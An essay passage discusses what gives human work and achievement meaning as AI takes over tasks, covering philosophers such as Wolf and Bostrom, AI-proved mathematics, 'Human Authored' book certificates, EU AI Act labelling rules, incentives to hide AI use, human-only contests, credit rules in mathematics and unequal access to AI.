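The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something worth loving and actively engage with it. Wolf discusses a version of the Greek myth in which the gods give Sisyphus a drug that makes him love rolling his stone uphill forever. He feels fulfilled, but his work is as futile as before, so Wolf thinks his life still lacks meaning.

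Another of her examples is a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. He is uncomfortably like the mathematician. He wants a text of a great novel, refuses to buy one, and gladly accepts the extra work, so by Suits's definition he is playing a game. But the mathematician has to engage more closely with the thing of value. She can't produce a proof without grasping how the parts of a network constrain one another, whereas the man could copy the novel in a language he can't read.

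Wolf says that philosophy and basketball have a value that doesn't depend on any one person's interest in them. Mathematics presumably does too, so unaided research can give a life meaning even if nobody needs the results. Being needed also doesn't guarantee meaning. Conscripts and assembly-line workers may do something valuable, but many find no meaning in it because they don't care about it.

The harder question for the mathematician is what counts as engaging with something. In the book version of the lectures, Wolf (2010) adds that a person must be "able to do something about it or with it". By 2014 Wolf was requiring people to be "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in a valuable project. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* takes this to mean that a meaningful life has to produce some good beyond the person living it. On that reading, a proof that nobody else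 reads and a machine could have supplied contributes very little. But in the lectures Wolf also counts honouring or affirming what one loves as engagement, and the mathematician clearly does that. This looser reading fits basketball better, since most players produce nothing except the game.

Waldinger says the people in his study stayed proud of good work that had meant something to them and to others. Awards mattered less in the end. This suggests that usefulness to others is important. But personal satisfaction and usefulness probably came together in most of those lives, so the study can't show whether people could be content with satisfaction alone.

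Wanting to be needed is also awkward. The nurse is needed because people are ill, but she would not want them to stay ill so she could keep her purpose. Hurka cites G. E. Moore's similar point that a perfect world could contain no compassion for real pain. People who want to be needed without wishing harm on anyone have to look for things that machines can't provide or needs that are not misfortunes.

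### Work that machines cannot do yet

Klainerman (2026) says in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many younger mathematicians now wonder whether a career in the subject still makes sense. He answers that proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is largely forgotten. Klainerman thinks AI has not shown that it can invent concepts as Galois did. In July, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years, and Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

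Klainerman may be right about the purpose of mathematics whatever AI can do, but his reassurance to young mathematicians also depends on AI remaining poor at inventing concepts. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns against this kind of defence, comparing it to the "god of the gaps", crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Each time machines acquire another ability, fewer remain unique to humans. Klainerman's essay already mentions claims of AI-generated progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer-checked proof followed in November. Mathematicians have not yet found a new type of mathematics in that proof, so it doesn't refute him, but a student choosing a career for the next forty years would be unwise to rely on AI remaining poor at inventing concepts.

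### What nobody else can do for you

Some goods are safer because no substitute, however capable, could provide them. For example, someone who wants to have run a marathon can't achieve that by sending a faster runner.

Understanding is one of these goods. A model can explain the inequality to the mathematician, but neither it nor the best human teacher can understand it for her. She could still ask for the proof tonight and spend the four months studying it, much as Tao wants mathematicians to digest results they did not find. Wanting to understand the inequality is therefore a reason to avoid the model only if searching for the proof would teach her more than reading it. It may, since she will learn which approaches fail, but a better AI tutor could change that. With Bostrom's brain editing, she could gain the understanding without studying, so it would no longer be a reason to do the work.

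*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a more practical reason to understand things. It describes a manager who approves an elegant market analysis without knowing which assumptions make it plausible. The manager can't challenge the analysis or see when to reject it. This argument may weaken as AI makes fewer mistakes. But even a flawless analysis would not settle which goals the company should pursue, and whoever decides that needs to understand the options.

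Self-expression is hard to delegate. Zoë Johnson King, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that outsourcing is fine where only the outcome counts, but she says of her own papers, "It matters to me that I wrote it." People can express themselves in borrowed words, as they do when they sign a birthday card. A widower might ask a chatbot for a poem about his wife and sincerely mean every line. But he doesn't find out what he would have said if he had spent a week writing it himself, and that might have surprised him.

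A model trained on all his letters might one day predict that poem word for word, but that would not mean he had said it, just as a detective who correctly guesses a confession has not made the suspect confess. Better AI can't change this, but it could make it impossible for his children to tell whether he wrote the poem, which may matter more to them than to him.

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says that if you care about satisfying a friend's wishes, and the friend wants you to do something yourself, you have a real purpose that no machine can take over. The host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. Even if an AI wrote a very good one, the couple could be disappointed that their guest had put no thought into it. The Independent mentions another of Bostrom's examples, a gift made by hand to express a feeling for someone.

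Arena Magazine's *a solved world* calls this the "gift of purpose", and Bostrom admits that the simplest version is a bit hokey. A friend who wants you to hop to the station just so that you have something to do has only invented a game for you. The couple's wish is different because they want to hear from the guest, who has known the bride for thirty years, and aren't trying to keep her busy.

Purposes of this kind depend more on what people want than on what AI can do, but AI may change what people want. A friend told Greenberg that she would still rather talk to him about her problems than to an AI, and he wondered whether that would be true next year. An AI may well replace him if she wants good advice, but neither an AI nor a wiser person could replace him if she wants him in particular to know how she is. Even a conscious AI that became her true friend would be an additional friend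 rather than a replacement for him.

Some traditions also need people. If a village choir has sung on the church steps every Christmas Eve for two hundred years, a loudspeaker might give the village better singing, but it would end the tradition. Bostrom makes the same point about robots that perform rituals on people's behalf, but he says it applies only to certain traditions. A lighthouse, for instance, is just as useful to ships whether a keeper or a timer switches it on.

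Mathematics has something in common with both. Machines can supply true theorems, but the conversation that Strogatz hears in Archimedes' letter needs people, and a mathematician continues it by finding something out and telling somebody. Mathematicians have some say in which of the two matters more. They might even come to accept machines as members of the conversation, as Minarik thinks communities may. More sociable AI would make that more likely, but mathematicians wouldn't have to accept a machine because of anything it could do.

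These goods may not be enough to fill a life. A wedding speech takes a few evenings, while research can occupy someone for forty years. In reply, Bostrom compares our quieter reasons for acting to the stars, which are there all day but invisible until the sun goes down. He thinks that once people no longer had to fight hunger and disease, they would notice these reasons, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. Nobody can test this yet. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests looking at the very rich, who already have most of what they need, but they are not an encouraging example. Bostrom imagines a billionaire with a 200-metre yacht who has to lengthen it when someone else builds a 210-metre one.

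The mathematician's case is more hopeful, because several of these goods can come from the same work. Suppose she works on the inequality every Thursday with a friend from graduate school, who wants them to solve it together. Each now has a reason not to ask the model for the answer, and the other didn't invent that reason to keep them busy. If the colleague asks again, she can tell him that her friend is coming on Thursday and would be sorry if she already knew the answer.

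## Arrangements that keep room for human achievement

Two friends who want to solve a problem themselves can agree not to ask a model for the answer. Employers, publishers and journals have to make rules for people who may not know or trust one another, some of whom would gain by breaking the rules.

### Changing the work

Danaher and Nyholm sketch four responses to achievement gaps at work and admit a weakness in each.

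| Response | What it might involve | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promote other good things about work | More say over tasks, new skills to master, better company | It may ring hollow if the job is stapling paper, and automation can also bring surveillance and fewer colleagues |
| Keep a human touch in the product | Workers add their own carvings to furniture that machines have made | "Work is not charity", so customers have to want the carvings |
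| Value what the team achieves | Workers take pride in the product, whatever their part in it | It may not console people who have moved to marginal tasks |
| Look outside work | Hobbies, sport, art and family projects | Machines may open the same gaps there |

Better company and pride in the team can make a job more satisfying, but they don't give the worker more to achieve. Danaher and Nyholm add that people can share in a team's achievement only if their tasks are essential to it. OpenAI's staff meet this condition for the Navier–Stokes proof if the agents would have failed without someone to move them between problems.

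Carving furniture gives people something to achieve. The furniture company Sticks already finishes every piece it sells with hand-drawn art. But in Newman and Bloom's experiment, people cared much less about handwork in furniture than in sculpture, so there may not be enough customers to support many such jobs.

Achievements outside work have the advantage that people choose them freely. However, a worker who loses a job also loses the income that would let them use the extra time.

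### Certificates for human-written books

Certificates address the loss of audience and income by helping readers who want human-written books find them. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on a book if people wrote all but a tiny amount of its text. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors may use AI to check spelling or make an index, but not to rewrite whole sentences. Using AI to develop the plot or characters goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if no AI-generated words appear in the book.

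The novelist with the ferry could not use the mark, since she kept about two thirds of the chatbot's sentences. A novelist who took the whole plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself is a harder case, because the formal definition covers only the text.

More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by the time the Authors Guild opened its certification scheme to non-members in 2026, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Society of Authors started a British scheme in March 2026, and over 1,400 authors had registered more than 2,000 books by September, as Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored*. Canada's writers' union followed in November. These figures show that writers want such a mark, but they don't show whether it helps sell books.

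The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on a signed promise, an identity check, a yearly limit on new titles and a public database. Authors who lie breach their licence and may have to pay heavy damages. The Guild points out that publishers also rely on authors' promises that their books are original. But AI text is harder to detect than plagiarism, because there is usually no single original that somebody might recognise.

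Accusations are just as hard to settle. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) reports that Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over concerns that she had used AI. Ballard denies having used it herself. A certificate would not have settled this, because it also rests on the author's word. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), one of the people behind the Canadian scheme complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through AI detectors. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human books would flag about 50 of the 5,000 American titles even if every author had been honest.

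### Duties to disclose AI content

Both the Guild and the Society of Authors would rather have laws that require labels on AI content. The European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that provide AI systems must put machine-readable marks on the text, pictures and sound the systems generate. They had until 2 December to do this for systems already on the market. People who use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and some texts that inform the public. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

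The rules are mainly meant to prevent deception and fraud, and they do little to identify human authorship. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, set out several limits:

- AI-generated fantasy novels need no visible label, so the AlphaPolis novel would not have needed one.
- A picture needs a label only if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely seem authentic. A painting of a dragon would not qualify.
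- A deepfake in an obviously artistic work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the enjoyment of it. This covers AI music in the style of an existing artist.
- A text needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Academic peer review counts, so a journal could publish an AI-written paper without a label.

The machine-readable marks could help more, because a publisher who finds one has evidence that AI was involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already set out how it will mark Claude's text. But enough rewriting may remove a mark, so its absence does not show that a person wrote the text. Source code is exempt, and that exemption presumably covers proofs in Lean.

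### Why makers hide their use of AI

Creators who disclose that they used AI can get lower ratings for their work. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article. People rated it slightly lower, by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, when they were told that its author had used AI tools. The drop was about the same whatever the author's race or gender.

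Two AI models also rated the article lower when its author disclosed using AI. Without the disclosure, one model favoured Black authors and the other favoured women, but these advantages largely disappeared with it. A 0.15-point difference would hardly matter to a single reader but could decide a contest between two nearly equal entries.

Suppose that disclosure would cost a maker an amount L, that getting caught hiding AI use would cost P, and that the chance of getting caught is q. A maker who cares only about money will hide it when

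L > q × P

If a novelist would lose $500 in sales by disclosing machine authorship and $10,000 by being caught hiding it, she is better off financially hiding it as long as the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent.

A label certifying that a person wrote a book becomes less informative as more people use it falsely. Imagine 1,000 new books, of which people wrote 700 and AI mostly wrote 300, and suppose all 700 human-written books carry the label. If a tenth of the other 300 also carry it, AI mostly wrote about 4 per cent of the labelled books. If half of them do, AI mostly wrote about 18 per cent. Readers can't easily correct for this. *Beauty Is Human* cites a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they judged whether people or machines had made pictures, sound and text.

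Raising the penalty for lying about using AI deters people only if somebody can detect the lies, and it does more harm to anyone wrongly accused. Better verification would look at how people worked, for example through dated drafts, though these are weak evidence if AI can fake them convincingly.

### Competitions for people only

Human-only competitions give people a chance to win that they would not have against machines. They work well in chess and Go because organisers can watch the players.

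Literary contests are harder to protect because entrants write at home. AlphaPolis barred novels generated mostly by AI only after one had won. Organisers could make finalists write under supervision, but writing for three hours in a room tests a different skill from working on a novel for two years. They could also question finalists about their choices, though a person can learn to explain a plot that a chatbot invented.

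A contest can also admit AI and judge only the result, or create a separate category for work made with AI. A separate category would give writers less reason to hide their use of AI, because they could disclose it and still win a prize. Writers who used AI might still enter the human category if its prize were worth more.

### Credit in journals and mathematics

Rules on credit address how much of a work its maker contributed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reserves credit for humans, but that doesn't settle how much each person deserves. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require authors to say in detail what they used AI for. His essay begins with an example, in which he says he used a chatbot to find legal precedents and to remind him of words when he could remember only their definitions, but wrote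 all the text himself.

Statements about AI use are useful if authors are honest, but editors usually can't check them. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University looked for these statements in all the new papers posted in two areas of mathematics during one week in September (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). This method can find only the AI use that authors admit.

Trombetti (2026) proposes in *ProofForum* a separate place where mathematicians can check, correct and attribute AI-generated results. Open discussion could reveal that an idea came from someone else's earlier paper, but readers could learn who thought of a step in a private chat only if the author published the chat.

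Guo (2026) makes a more radical proposal in *Evaluating mathematical merit*. Guo would give credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, which might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Work that the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand.

Guo's rule would remove much of the reason to hide AI use, because nobody would gain credit by pretending to have done routine steps by hand. But it would give the mathematician who spent four months on her inequality no credit for any step a standard model could supply, though Bradford, Hurka and Hirji would all say she had achieved something. The rule may suit a hiring committee that wants to know what a person can add to the tools, but it is a poor measure of achievement. It will also leave less to credit as the tools improve.

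*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. This would leave mathematicians more chances to solve such problems first, but companies would have to give up some of their best publicity.

### What protection costs

Protecting human work can deprive the public of something better or cheaper. When AlphaPolis cancelled the printed edition of its winning novel, readers who had voted for the book could no longer expect a printed copy. In the Astral Codex Ten test, the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were AI-made, so a gallery that banned such pictures would have excluded them. A village theatre that can't afford a composer might go without new music if it could not use AI.

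Certificates avoid this drawback because they leave every other book on sale. A request to stop testing mathematical problems has a greater drawback, since everyone may wait longer for the answers. In medicine, a similar delay could lead to deaths.

Protection can also favour established makers. A novelist who published ten books before chatbots existed has a reputation to support her word, while a newcomer has only her signed statement. The British certificate is still open only to members of the Society of Authors. The Guild's $10 fee per title for non-members is a small obstacle, but its rule on editing may be a larger one. A writer working in her second language can't use the mark if AI rewrites her sentences, while one who pays a human editor to rewrite just as many can, because the mark certifies only that humans wrote the text.

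Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn in *AI and Mathematical Research* that blanket bans may also lead people to hide their use of AI.

### Who gets the remaining achievements

Even rules that work may leave most of the remaining achievements to a few people. Danaher and Nyholm say that creative and supervisory work, which lets people keep the most credit, goes largely to an elite. Karlan thinks inequality is the main threat AI poses to achievement. Great achievements usually take years of training, and people who can afford the training can also afford better AI. In competitive fields, people without better AI may fall behind even if they try just as hard. Karlan expects more fields to become like motorsport, where young drivers need a lot of financial backing.

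Karlan argues that it matters if the rich get better at Go, because no valuable activity should belong only to people with money. Karlan adds that graduate school places and research jobs are competitive too.

Karlan accepts that AI could reduce inequality if most people had access to it and it helped those who were behind catch up. Chess websites already include strong programs that can train players who have no other resources. Karlan said he would be very surprised to see free programs as powerful as AlphaGo. He was too pessimistic about Go, since anyone can download KataGo for free, and it beats professionals who start with a two-stone advantage. But free access is not enough to make people equal. Lee says the gap between the top players and the rest has still widened, because the best players learn more from the programs.

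Mathematics is closer to what Karlan fears, because few people could run 10,000 agents on one problem, as OpenAI did. Alfes and colleagues make it a principle that access to AI must not worsen existing inequalities.

Others see AI as opening these fields to people who lacked training. Shanmu Jin, a neurosurgery resident, posted the first proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, and Liam Price solved a 60-year-old problem without advanced training. Someone who has never learned to draw can now illustrate a story for her children. These results were once out of reach for them, but a person who only asks for a result achieves little by getting it.

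AI can help more people achieve things when they use it to learn. An AI tutor could have given Woolf's Judith some of the schooling she missed, but she would also have needed time away from the housework. For people in her position today, paid time to write might help more than a certificate on the finished book.
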